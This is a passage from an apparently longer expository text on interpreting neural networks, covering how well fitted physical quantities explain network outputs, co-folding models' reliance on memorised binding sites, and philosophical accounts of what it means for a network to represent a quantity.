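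Their tentative explanation is that the two quantities improve the same decisions in different ways. The winning formula better describes W jets, which have two clusters, while the number of particles better describes the quark and gluon jets in the background. Either one moves the line between the two classes in much the same way.

#### Starting almost from scratch

The researchers then repeated the search, starting with only the jet's mass and its momentum perpendicular to the beam. After the search added seven more quantities, the small network performed as well as the large one.

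| Quantity added | AUC | ADO with the large network |
|---|---|---|
| (mass and momentum only) | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Energetic particles at small angles | 0.938 | 0.957 |
| Weak particles at wide angles | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Number of particles | 0.948 | 0.969 |
| Momentum-weighted, small angles | 0.949 | 0.971 |
| Sum of 1/z, which favours the weakest particles | 0.950 | 0.971 |
| Momentum-weighted, at least four directions | 0.952 | 0.973 |
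| Weakest particles at small angles | 0.953 | 0.974 |

The same network now has two translations, one with seven known quantities and one with nine. They have the same AUC and almost the same ADO, but jet mass is the only one of the original six quantities in the longer list. A physicist who had seen only one of these lists could easily have taken it for *the* strategy the network had learned.

Even a network trained on 488 quantities at once, with an AUC of 0.9535, reached an ADO of only 0.978. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise from training, which could be checked by measuring the ADO between two copies of the large network trained from different random starting weights.

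The ADO was important for the search itself. When the researchers picked candidates by how well they corrected the small network's actual mistakes, the AUC never rose above 0.951. Some W jets look just like ordinary jets, so a search that focuses on mistakes concentrates on pairs that no classifier could order correctly. Using the large network's ordering as the guide avoids this, because the large network gets those pairs wrong too.

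The procedure adds one quantity at a time, so it can miss two quantities that are useful only together. *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets* (2022) applies the same kind of search to a network that identifies jets in which some particles are invisible to the detector.

### Two networks for magnets

In the jet study, several quantities could explain one network. The reverse also happens, when networks trained for the same task match different quantities.

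The Ising model is a simplified magnet made of a grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), in which neighbouring spins tend to line up. At low temperatures, most spins point the same way. Above a critical temperature of about 2.27, in the model's units, this order disappears. Two quantities track the change. Magnetisation is the absolute value of the average spin. Energy depends on how many neighbours agree and is, up to a minus sign, the average product of neighbouring spins.

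Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, trained networks to tell ordered grids of 28 × 28 spins from disordered ones. Each network processes the grid in small patches, averages the results over all patches, and turns the average into a probability. Wetzel and Scherzer varied the patch size.

With patches of a single spin, the output followed the magnetisation perfectly and did not follow the energy. With patches of two neighbouring spins, it was the other way round. The two-spin network was also far more accurate, with a cross-entropy error of about 0.0000001 on new grids, compared with 0.19 for the single-spin network and 0.69 for random guessing.

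This match is better supported than most, because part of it follows from the design. A spin has only two possible values, so any function of one spin can be written as a constant plus a multiple of the spin. Averaging that function over the grid gives a constant plus a multiple of the average spin. The single-spin network's output can therefore depend only on the average spin, and the plots were needed only to show how. An ordinary network that receives the whole grid at once has no such restriction, so it could compute either quantity, or neither, and still sort the grids well.

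### How much two good matches must overlap

Suppose two candidate quantities both match an output closely. They must then also match each other, and it's possible to work out how closely.

Rescale the output Y and the quantities Q₁ and Q₂ so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let r₁ and r₂ be the quantities' correlations with the output. Each quantity then splits into a part that follows the output and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it:

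Q₁ = r₁Y + √(1 − r₁²) E₁

Q₂ = r₂Y + √(1 − r₂²) E₂

The leftovers E₁ and E₂ also have a variance of 1. To get the correlation between Q₁ and Q₂, multiply the two lines and take the average. The terms that mix Y with a leftover average to zero, so

correlation of Q₁ and Q₂ = r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) × (correlation of E₁ and E₂).

No correlation can be lower than −1. The correlation of Q₁ and Q₂ is therefore at least

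r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If both quantities have an R² of 0.98 with the output, r₁r₂ is 0.98 and √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) is 0.02, so their correlation with each other is at least 0.96. It is 0.96 if the parts of the two quantities that the output doesn't account for are exact opposites, and 0.98 if those parts are unrelated.

When the two R² values are equal, the bound simplifies to 2R² − 1, which is 0.8 when R² is 0.9 and zero when R² is 0.5. Two uncorrelated quantities can each explain half of an output's variance, for example if the output is their sum.

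On the simulated faults in the aftershock study, the three best quantities therefore had to be nearly the same, at least after the averaging and the sigmoid. Finding that all three matched the network was closer to one discovery than to three, and a small lead in R² is weak evidence for one candidate over another. But the bound holds only for the inputs used in the calculation. Two quantities that correlate at 0.96 around a simulated fault could be very different elsewhere.

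### What inflates a match

A high R² sounds like evidence of a specific connection between a quantity and a network. Often it would have been fairly high anyway.

Several quantities can match a network's outputs at once partly because researchers usually calculate them from the same numbers that the network receives. If two inputs, a and b, are each a random number between 0 and 1, a network that outputs a + b isn't calculating √(a² + b²), but the two have an R² of 0.95 because both grow when either input grows. The absolute sum and the von Mises value are related in a similar way. So 0.98 is less impressive than it would be for a quantity that someone had measured independently.

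A narrow range of inputs has a similar effect. Over speeds from 0 to 100 km/h, a linear function of speed explains 94% of the variance in kinetic energy. Between 95 and 105 km/h it explains 99.98%, because a short piece of almost any smooth curve is nearly straight. The outputs of a braking network tested only at motorway speeds would match speed, speed squared and speed cubed about equally well.

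Samples that lie close together in space cause a different problem because they are not independent. Neighbouring cubes of rock have almost the same stress, so 10,000 cubes may contain much less information than 10,000 independent samples would. In an extreme case, a map of 10,000 cells could consist of four large blocks with the same values throughout each block, which gives only four data points. If two unrelated quantities follow bell curves, their correlation across four points will be above 0.9 or below −0.9 one time in ten. With 10,000 independent points, this would practically never happen.

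The problem gets worse when researchers test many candidates. With 40 unrelated quantities and the same four blocks, the chance that at least one has a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 is more than 98%. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the best candidate on some of the data and calculating its R² on the rest. The two parts have to be independent, so for aftershocks they should come from different earthquakes rather than different cubes around the same one.

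The mix of candidates on the list also matters. About four fifths of those in the jet study were sensitive to very weak or closely spaced particles in a way that theorists usually try to avoid, and so were the first three that the second search picked. Faucett and colleagues point out that such quantities may be useful for recognizing W bosons, or the search may have picked them just because the list contained so many.

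### What the last 2% can contain

An R² of 0.98 leaves 2% of the variance unexplained, and the figure gives no information about where that 2% is.

Suppose a network's predictions of the braking distances of 1,000 cars have a standard deviation of 20 metres. Their squared differences from the average add up to 1,000 × 20², or 400,000. If a formula's squared errors add up to 2% of this, or 8,000, the formula could be wrong by about 2.8 metres for every car. It could also be exactly right for 995 cars and 40 metres too short for the other five, since 5 × 40² is also 8,000.

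If those five cars are the ones on ice, the network has learned an effect of ice that the formula omits. Replacing the network with the formula would then lose the most important thing the network had learned. R² is 0.98 in both cases, so it is worth plotting the errors and looking at the largest ones before relying on the average.

### Inputs on which the candidates disagree

When two quantities nearly always change together, it helps to look for inputs on which they don't, because more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

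For example, an 800 kg car at 20 m/s and a 3,200 kg van at 10 m/s both have a kinetic energy of 160 kJ, but the van has twice the car's momentum and a quarter of its speed squared. In ordinary traffic, all three quantities might closely match the outputs of a network that predicts braking distance. For this pair, however, a network that follows kinetic energy should give both vehicles the same distance, while one that follows momentum should give the van twice the car's distance, and one that follows speed squared should give it a quarter.

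A similar test is possible for the Ising networks. If all the spins in the top half of a grid point up and all those in the bottom half point down, the magnetisation is zero, as in a disordered grid, but almost all neighbouring spins point the same way. The single-spin network should classify this grid as disordered, and the two-spin network should classify it as ordered.

The aftershock network gives the same output for stress changes that differ only in their signs, although their von Mises values can be very different.

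Another way to separate candidates is to hold one of them constant. Wetzel and colleagues did this with a network trained to decide whether two observations of a planet's position and velocity came from the same orbit. Both energy and angular momentum stay constant along an orbit, so the network could use either. The single number inside the network matched angular momentum, with an R² of 0.99, and did not follow the energy. The researchers then retrained the network on new orbits that all had the same angular momentum. It was right about 99% of the time, and the number now followed the energy.

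This result shows what else could be learned, but it doesn't show what the original network had learned, because the retrained network is a different one. It also shows how a match can go unnoticed. The researchers' first fits to the new number failed because energy includes a term for one divided by the distance from the sun, and their formulas contained only powers and products of the inputs. Once they added that term, R² rose to 0.91.

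A network can behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data, so a bad answer there doesn't prove that its ordinary answers come from the wrong quantity. But such an answer does limit any claim that the network has learned a law of physics, since the law should still work on unusual inputs.

### Co-folding models and impossible binding sites

Researchers have tried this on co-folding models, which predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with a small molecule attached to it, called a ligand. Most drugs are ligands. On a standard test, AlphaFold3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

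Physical forces determine where a ligand sits. Opposite charges attract, hydrogen bonds hold the molecules together, and two atoms cannot occupy the same space. The models' predictions agree well with the results of these forces. The models may have learned the forces, or they may recognize the type of protein and put the ligand where ligands usually go. Both explanations lead to the same prediction for natural proteins.

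Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, made up proteins for which they don't. They took every amino acid whose side chain touched the ligand and replaced it in one of three ways:

- **Removal:** every one becomes glycine, the smallest amino acid, so the side chains that held the ligand are gone.
- **Packing:** every one becomes phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so the pocket fills up.
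- **Inversion:** each one becomes an amino acid with very different size and polarity.

They tested four models: AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

#### What the models predicted

The main test case was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Eleven amino acids touch the ATP. With the normal protein, all four models put the ATP in the right position, with errors from 0.2 ångströms for AlphaFold3 to 2.2 ångströms for RoseTTAFold All-Atom.

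After removal, all four models still put the ATP in the same place. After packing, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside a pocket that should have been full, while the other two moved it somewhat but kept it near the old site. Inversion did not move it out of the pocket either. Several predictions contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

CDK2 was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on MEK1 with a drug-like ligand, a structure none of the models had trained on. Three models placed the ligand almost correctly in the normal protein and kept it there through all three changes. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced the ligand even in the normal protein.

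They then ran AlphaFold3 on 285 protein-ligand complexes. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly in the unaltered protein stayed within 2 ångströms of their original position after each type of change. The model's confidence score gave little warning of this. Among predictions scoring above 80, between 42% and 52% had the ligand in its original position after the changes, compared with 78% for unaltered proteins.

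The researchers also replaced the negatively charged end of the ligand, ATP, with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. Even with three positive charges, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule only partly out of the site, and the other two models hardly moved it.

#### How strong the evidence is

These tests depend on knowing the right answer for proteins that nobody has made. To check those answers, Masters and colleagues simulated the forces on the atoms and estimated how often the ligand would be bound.

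| CDK2 binding site | Share of the time ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Normal | 61% |
| Removal | 42% |
| Packing | 0% |
| Inversion | 0% |

The removal test is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone, so a model that leaves it in place is not clearly wrong. The packing and inversion tests are much better evidence, because according to the simulations the ATP should not be there at all.

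The simulations also cast doubt on an apparent success. When the researchers added chemical groups to a glucose molecule to stop it from binding, Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the binding pocket after the first group was added, and they counted this as the expected response. But in the simulation, glucose was still bound 81% of the time with one added group, and 6% of the time with two.

Co-folding models learn from structures in which a ligand is bound, so in effect they predict where a ligand goes *if* it binds. The question could therefore be considered unfair, since the old pocket might be a reasonable guess even for a badly damaged site. The overlapping atoms, however, would be wrong under any reading of the task.

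Masters and colleagues suggest that the prediction stays the same because most of the input does. Besides the protein's own sequence, most of these models receive the sequences of related proteins from a database, and changing eleven amino acids hardly affects which relatives the database search finds.

#### Newer evidence

Later work has tested the rival explanation on real molecules. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 complexes published after the training cutoffs of AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a similar model, Protenix. All four did well when the training data contained a similar ligand in a similar pocket, and got steadily worse as the similarity fell. The models usually found the right pocket but had more trouble placing an unfamiliar ligand inside it.

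Škrinjar and colleagues also looked at a version of Boltz-1 that adds physics-inspired corrections while it generates a structure. The corrections removed most of the physically impossible shapes, but the model still depended just as much on similar training examples. A prediction can therefore be physically possible even if the model produced it from memorized examples.

*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted and measured changes in protein shape, and found that AlphaFold3 and the newer Boltz-2 also had limited accuracy for natural mutations, particularly those that change the structure a lot.

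These models seem to have learned some physics. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) developed a way to sample even the rare structures that Boltz-2 can produce, and found signs of both physics and memorization. Boltz-2 greatly overestimates how stable familiar structures are. For example, it gives a small protein called chignolin a 0.0025% chance of being unfolded, while experiments put it at about 45%. But when a second drug competes for the same pocket in the protein p38α, Boltz-2 correctly moves the first drug to another site, although both arrangements resemble structures in its training data.

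Src is a protein that switches between an inactive and an active form. Boltz-2 produced only the inactive form, but the parts that moved most in its predictions were largely the parts that move when the real protein switches on, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Hasyim compared this with a simpler explanation, that parts further from the protein's core move more, which gave a rank correlation of 0.56.

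## What it means for a network to represent a quantity

Machine learning researchers often call any set of hidden activations a representation, whatever those activations do. In that sense, every network represents its inputs. But someone who asks whether a braking network represents kinetic energy usually wants to know whether its activations encode that quantity, and whether its predictions would be worse if they did not. Philosophers have tried to define this stronger sense precisely.

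### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and described an experiment for each. They were meant for language models, which process text, but they make sense for any network with a hidden layer. Choose a layer, so that the network has a part before it, which turns the input into activations, and a part after it, which turns the activations into an output. Choose a task too, meaning a set of inputs and a way to score the outputs. The activations represent a quantity if these conditions hold:

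1. **Information:** the pattern of activations carries information about the quantity.
2. **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to be wrong about the quantity on some input.

The test for information is whether a probe can predict the quantity from the activations on new inputs. The mutual information between a quantity Z and the activations h is

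I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the quantity and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. Suppose half of the vehicles in a data set are heavy and half are light, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe with an average error of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about weight. Information can also be partial. The activations of the exclusive-or network that works with differences show whether the input contains exactly one 1, but not whether it contains none or two. Harding counts the condition as met if some probe's average error is below a threshold, and as failed if no probe gets that low, so whether partial information is enough depends on the threshold.

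A hidden unit's activation is informative only in relation to its activations for other inputs. If the unit has the value 7 for one vehicle, we learn nothing about that vehicle's kinetic energy until we know what values the unit takes for other vehicles.

Researchers test for use by removing the information about the quantity from the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse. Harding adds that it must get worse in an expected way. Suppose a language model predicts the next word after "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, that is evidence that the model used the information. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", it has changed tense but still favors the singular. That result isn't evidence that it used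 the information about number, and the intervention more likely damaged something else. The condition fails if the information is present but removing it doesn't affect performance on the task.

The test for misrepresentation starts with an error in the network's output. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Its activations may mark "waltzes" as a verb. If they do, changing them to mark it as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. Similarly, suppose a network predicts too short a braking distance for a car with a trailer. If raising the activations to the value for the true kinetic energy corrects the prediction, the network had misrepresented the kinetic energy.

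A network with no information about a quantity doesn't misrepresent it, because nothing in the network could be wrong about that quantity. Smoke does carry information about fire, but it also fails the misrepresentation condition, because smoke from a machine at a concert isn't an error about fire.

Harding calls the conditions building blocks for a theory of representation, and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Evidence that a network meets them can be stronger or weaker but never complete, because nobody can try every probe or check that an intervention left every other quantity unchanged.

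### Standards for a belief

One quantity a language model might represent is whether a sentence is true. It might mark sentences internally as true or false and use the mark when generating text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for treating such a mark as a belief, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right about questions on which the model should have true beliefs. A mark that is no better than chance on well-known facts fails.
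- **Coherence:** the marks are roughly consistent with each other, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations of sentences. Marking both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true fails.
- **Uniformity:** one way of reading the marks works for every subject. A mark that works for sentences about numbers but not for sentences about cities fails.
- **Use:** the model tends to use the marks as one would use beliefs. If someone switches the marks from true to false and the model does just as well, they fail.

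To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. The model normally picks the umbrella. If it picks the newspaper after someone changes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, that suggests it was relying on that belief.

Accuracy alone is not enough, because researchers can only measure it on settled facts, where true statements are almost always also easy to check online or believed by most Westerners. This is the same problem as with kinetic energy and momentum in ordinary traffic. Herrmann and Levinstein saw it in probes trained by Azaria and Mitchell. The probes seemed to read a model's beliefs with high accuracy, but the training sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on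 common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had found something other than truth.

Coherence doesn't solve the problem either, because "most Westerners believe this" is also fairly consistent from one sentence to the next. Uniformity would help more, but there is some evidence against it. In other research, the direction in activation space that separates true from false sentences about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative wordings.

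Herrmann and Levinstein write that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties in general. They do seem to have counterparts for physical quantities, which obey laws. If a network represents kinetic energy coherently, the value it represents should quadruple when a car's speed doubles. If the representation is also uniform, we should be able to read that value in the same way for cars and vans.

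### Does decoding a brain show what it represents?

Neuroscientists argued about much the same question before language models existed. In a typical experiment, people look at pictures while a scanner measures activity in small blocks of their brain tissue. Researchers then train a classifier to predict from this activity which picture a person was seeing. If it succeeds, they often conclude that the part of the brain they measured represents whatever distinguishes the pictures.

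Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They first set out the case for it:

1. If a classifier can tell two patterns of activity apart, the patterns contain information about what caused them.
2. If the brain stores information in a code, there must be some way to decode it.
3. To represent something is to carry information about it in a form that the rest of the brain can use.
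4. The usual classifiers only compute a weighted sum of the activity, which is roughly what a single neuron can do with its inputs. So if such a classifier can read the information, the brain probably can too.

They object to the last step. A classifier will use any difference between the patterns that helps it, whether or not the brain uses that difference. The primary visual cortex is a good example because scientists know a lot about it. Its neurons respond to the orientation of lines, and neurons with the same preferred orientation sit together in columns. Scanners are usually too coarse to pick out these columns, yet classifiers can still tell from a scan which orientation a person saw. Researchers disagree about how. The classifiers may be relying on the way the scanner's blocks happen to overlap the columns, or on activity caused by the edges of the picture.

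Motion is an even clearer case. Most neurons in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. But in one experiment, a classifier was right 86% of the time using activity from the primary visual cortex and only 65% of the time using activity from V5/MT+. Failure to decode can also be misleading. Single-neuron recordings show that certain areas of the macaque brain strongly represent face identity, but researchers could not decode identity from scans of those areas.

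The best reply is to connect decoding with behaviour. In one experiment, people judged the shapes of objects while researchers tried to decode the type of shape from two parts of the visual system. In the lateral occipital cortex, decoding worked only when people answered correctly. In earlier visual areas, decoding did not depend on whether the answers were correct. This suggests that people's answers depended on the information in the lateral occipital cortex.

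Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but don't think it is enough, because information that the brain ignores can still correlate with information that it uses. They want a model of how the activity leads to the response. For example, a standard theory of decision-making predicts that people should categorise a picture faster when the activity lies further from the boundary between two categories, and experiments have found this. An artifact of the scan would be unlikely to predict how fast people respond.

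Decoding is therefore still evidence, but only one piece among several. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes it with suitable modesty as a way to find out whether a weighted sum can extract the information. Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, similarly writes of "provisional representations".

Artificial networks avoid part of this problem because researchers can read every activation exactly, without relying on a coarse scanner. They can also change any activation and measure the effect on the output. But a probe, like a classifier trained on brain scans, can use information that the network itself does not use.

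### Four hard cases

#### A thermometer

The height of the liquid in a thermometer carries information about temperature, so the thermometer meets the information condition. The thermometer doesn't use that information, whereas a thermostat uses it to turn on the heating when the room gets cold.

It is less obvious whether a thermometer can be wrong. One hanging in direct sunlight might show 30 °C when the air is at 22 °C. We call this an error because people use the thermometer to measure the air, even though the height of the liquid matches the liquid's own temperature.

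In the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense of "information", nothing can carry the information that it is 30 °C unless it is 30 °C. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that representing can't be the same as carrying information in this sense, or it would be impossible to misrepresent anything. Representation also needs a standard of correctness. A thermometer gets one from the people who make and read it. For a network, the standard could come from training, which adjusts the weights to do a particular job. Harding draws on a theory of this kind by the philosopher Nicholas Shea.

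#### A unit that feeds nothing

Suppose a hidden unit in a weather network tracks temperature perfectly, and all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe would read the temperature from it without error, but deleting the unit would change nothing else in the network.

Under the decoder's dictum, this unit would be strong evidence that the network represents temperature. Under both Harding's account and Herrmann and Levinstein's, the unit doesn't represent temperature, because the network doesn't use the unit.

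Suppose instead that the unit affects the output only when the temperature is above 60 °C, which never happens in the weather data. For Harding, whether the unit represents temperature depends on the task, so it does not represent temperature for forecasting real weather but could for a task that includes such heat. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this for practical work on language models but argues that a general account of representation should not depend on the task.

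#### A unit that tracks a close proxy

A network that predicts whether it will snow or rain at mountain weather stations might have a hidden unit that tracks altitude. Because high stations are usually colder, a probe could predict temperature from this unit quite well, and removing the unit's information would make the forecasts worse in the way we would expect if the unit represented temperature.

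On an unusually warm day at a high station, the network predicts snow, but it rains. If someone sets the unit to the value it normally has at a low, warm station, the network correctly predicts rain. Two descriptions fit this result equally well. Either the unit misrepresented temperature and the intervention corrected it, or the unit represented altitude correctly and the network relied on altitude when it shouldn't have.

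Harding's requirement that an intervention leave everything else unchanged can separate temperature from altitude. This intervention also changed the information about altitude, so it wasn't a fair test for temperature. But someone has to think of altitude and train a probe for it first, just as someone has to list a quantity as a candidate before it can be matched to a network's outputs. An easy test is then to compare a cold day with a warm one at a single station. The altitude there never changes, so a unit that tracks altitude will stay the same.

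A related mistake is to decode the right information in the wrong form. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The decoder could learn to translate because each decimal number corresponds to exactly one binary number. Similarly, a powerful enough probe could compute kinetic energy from a layer that holds only mass and speed.

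#### A quantity spread over many units

Physicists describe a charged particle by its mass m and its charge q. In *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020) point out that storing m + q and m − q instead, in some fixed units, would lose no information.

If one hidden unit stores the sum of the mass and the charge, and another stores the mass minus the charge, then a mass of 3 and a charge of 1 give the units the values 4 and 2. Neither value is the mass, but half their sum is. A probe that reads both units therefore finds the mass easily, while someone who checks one unit at a time could miss it. Interventions also have to take both units into account. Raising the mass from 3 to 4 without changing the charge requires raising both units by 1. Raising only the first unit by 1 would add a half to both the mass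 and the charge.

Harding's conditions work well in this case because they apply to the whole pattern of activations. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues still consider mass and charge the more meaningful pair, since some questions about a particle depend only on its mass and hardly any depend only on m + q. That is a reason to prefer one format over the other, but the network represents the mass in both.

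It gets harder if the combination changes from one kind of input to another. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that deep networks often work like this, with many fragments that are each reliable in a limited area and internal variables that don't line up with the natural ones. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that one network may contain several kinds of representation in several formats. Such a network would fail the uniformity requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it tracks the quantity in some sense but has no single representation of it. They add that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, and that better methods might find order in what now looks like fragments.

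### Where the accounts disagree

These accounts all require that a representation carry information about what it represents, and those written for artificial networks also require that the network use that information. The requirement that a representation can be wrong is more controversial. Harding includes it because representation is supposed to explain a network's successes, and misrepresentation its failures. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for beliefs, since anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

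*Representation in large language models* rejects the condition for another reason, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. A braking network could represent kinetic energy correctly and still predict the wrong distance because it mishandles ice, or represent it incorrectly and predict the right distance because a second error cancels the first. This seems correct, but it only shows that explaining a failure takes more than one fact. If nothing could count as getting the quantity wrong, it would be hard to say how representing it differs from merely varying with it.

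In *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, Favela and Machery discuss their finding that neuroscientists and psychologists seem uncertain about which brain activity counts as representation.

### The case for doing without the word

The philosopher Frances Egan argues that scientists could explain how a brain does something without saying what its states represent. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) presents her argument in order to answer it. According to Egan, a complete explanation needs the mathematical function that the system computes, the steps it takes to compute that function, and an account of which internal states normally vary with which things in the world. She treats statements about what a state represents as a gloss that helps readers see why the theory matters.

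Egan's first reason is that scientists have too much freedom in choosing the label. A brain area that responds to faces also responds to face-like shapes, and to two dots above a curved line. Scientists call it a face representation because they are interested in faces. The snow network has the same ambiguity as long as altitude and temperature are correlated.

The physical label for a network's output can change while the network stays the same. Suppose a network multiplies one input by the square of another and halves the result. If the inputs are mass and speed, the output is kinetic energy. If they are a spring's stiffness and the distance it has stretched, the output is the energy stored in the spring. The weights and activations could be identical in both cases, so it is hard to see how "kinetic energy" could be part of the explanation of how the network works.

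Heemskerk replies that scientists don't always have this freedom, because what a system can tell apart and decode limits what it can represent. The main example is a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao. The aftershock network is a simple example: it can't distinguish stress changes that differ only in their signs, so it can't represent the exact von Mises stress, however useful that label might be to a seismologist. But this reply doesn't help with the spring, because nothing inside the network distinguishes a spring from a moving car. Settling that case would require looking outside the network, for example at its training data.

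Another objection comes from Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies, who argue that neuroscientists can't find the relevant brain activity without first deciding what it might represent. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that neuroscientists have to look for some experimental variable, such as a feature of the stimulus. But a variable can guide a search without being part of the final explanation. Similarly, researchers choose a quantity before they train a probe, but their choice doesn't show that the network represents that quantity.

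Most work on networks loses little by adopting the deflationary view. Suppose a paper reports that kinetic energy can be decoded from a certain layer, and that changing it there changes the predicted braking distance by the right amount. Adding that the network "represents" kinetic energy predicts no further result. The word is most useful for explaining mistakes, because it implies a value that the network should have had. Even then, a deflationist can say that the activations normally vary with kinetic energy but stopped doing so for cars with trailers, and both sides would need to run the same experiments.

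| Condition | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Information (or accuracy) | How well a probe predicts the quantity on new inputs, including inputs on which close proxies differ from it |
| Use | Whether the output changes as expected when someone removes or changes the information and leaves other quantities alone |
| Possibility of error | Whether correcting the activations improves the output on inputs where the network fails |
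| Coherence | Whether the decoded values obey the relations that the quantity must obey |
| Uniformity | Whether one probe works on different kinds of input without retraining |

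## Whether matching outputs show what happens inside

People often go straight from a match to a claim about what a network represents. With its steps written out, the argument is:

1. On some set of inputs, the network's outputs match a physical quantity.
2. The best explanation of the match is that the network computes the quantity.
3. A network that computes a quantity represents it.
4. So the network represents the quantity.

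Freeborn describes a similar argument in the debate over whether deep networks understand anything. One side holds that understanding best explains their impressive performance. Such arguments depend on how the favoured explanation compares with its rivals. The third premise depends on what it takes to represent something, which philosophers dispute, but most of the problems are with the second premise.

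### What a perfect match does show

If a network's output equals kinetic energy on every input, the network computes kinetic energy. Kinetic energy can usually be decoded from the last hidden layer too. If the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, a probe with the same weights will recover it. When the match is imperfect, the probe has the same error as the output, so an output with an R² of 0.98 gives a probe with the same R² on those inputs.

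In this sense the conclusion is true, but it only repeats the first premise. Scientists usually want to know how the network got to its output. It might have squared the speed and multiplied by half the mass, or done something no physicist would recognise. They learn something new from the argument only if the second premise means that the network reaches its output through the steps a physicist would use.

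### Two networks for the energy of a spring

A weight on a spring has potential energy from the stretch of the spring and kinetic energy from its motion. If x is the weight's distance from its rest position and v is its velocity, then in suitable units the potential energy is x², the kinetic energy is v², and the total is x² + v².

Two networks can both output the total, x² + v², with different hidden units. In both networks, each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs x and v, and the output unit adds the results. The hidden units of the separating network compute x² and v². Those of the mixing network compute (x + v)²/2 and (x − v)²/2, which also add up to x² + v² because the terms in xv cancel.

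| Position and velocity (x, v) | Kinetic energy | Separating network's hidden units | Mixing network's hidden units | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | (1, 4) | (4.5, 0.5) | 5 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | (4, 1) | (4.5, 0.5) | 5 |
| (1, −2) | 4 | (1, 4) | (0.5, 4.5) | 5 |

The mixing network has the same hidden values for (1, 2) and (2, 1), although the kinetic energy is 4 in one case and 1 in the other, so no probe could recover the kinetic energy from its hidden layer. However, its hidden layer does distinguish whether the weight is moving away from the rest position or back toward it. The first hidden unit is larger than the second when the weight is moving away, and smaller when it is moving back. The separating network has the same hidden values in both cases.

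The exclusive-or networks agreed on four inputs and disagreed elsewhere, so a further test could have distinguished them. These two networks agree on every possible input, so no additional output data could distinguish them. A physicist who saw the perfect match and concluded that the network adds kinetic and potential energy would be right about one network and wrong about the other.

There are infinitely many such networks, because turning the x and v axes by any angle before squaring gives the same output. The mixing network in effect turns them by 45 degrees. Kinetic energy can be recovered only if the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees.

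Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a more general result for networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear function. For example, a network with one hidden unit can double a number with weights of 2 and 1, or with weights of 0.5 and 4. An input of 3 gives a hidden value of 6 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, and an output of 6 in both. With more hidden units, the hidden activations can vary much more freely, and the hidden layer can keep or discard information that the task doesn't need. Braun and colleagues chose weights that made a plot of the hidden activations look like an elephant, while the network still did its task perfectly. They found that neither low error on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs removes this freedom, so a network's accuracy doesn't show which solution it has.

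### One picture drawn in two ways

All this shows what is possible. Training might still lead to the physicist's solution nearly every time.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces a single image, such as a skull. These networks are unusually easy to study because the image shows all the outputs, and each hidden unit's activations can also be plotted as an image.

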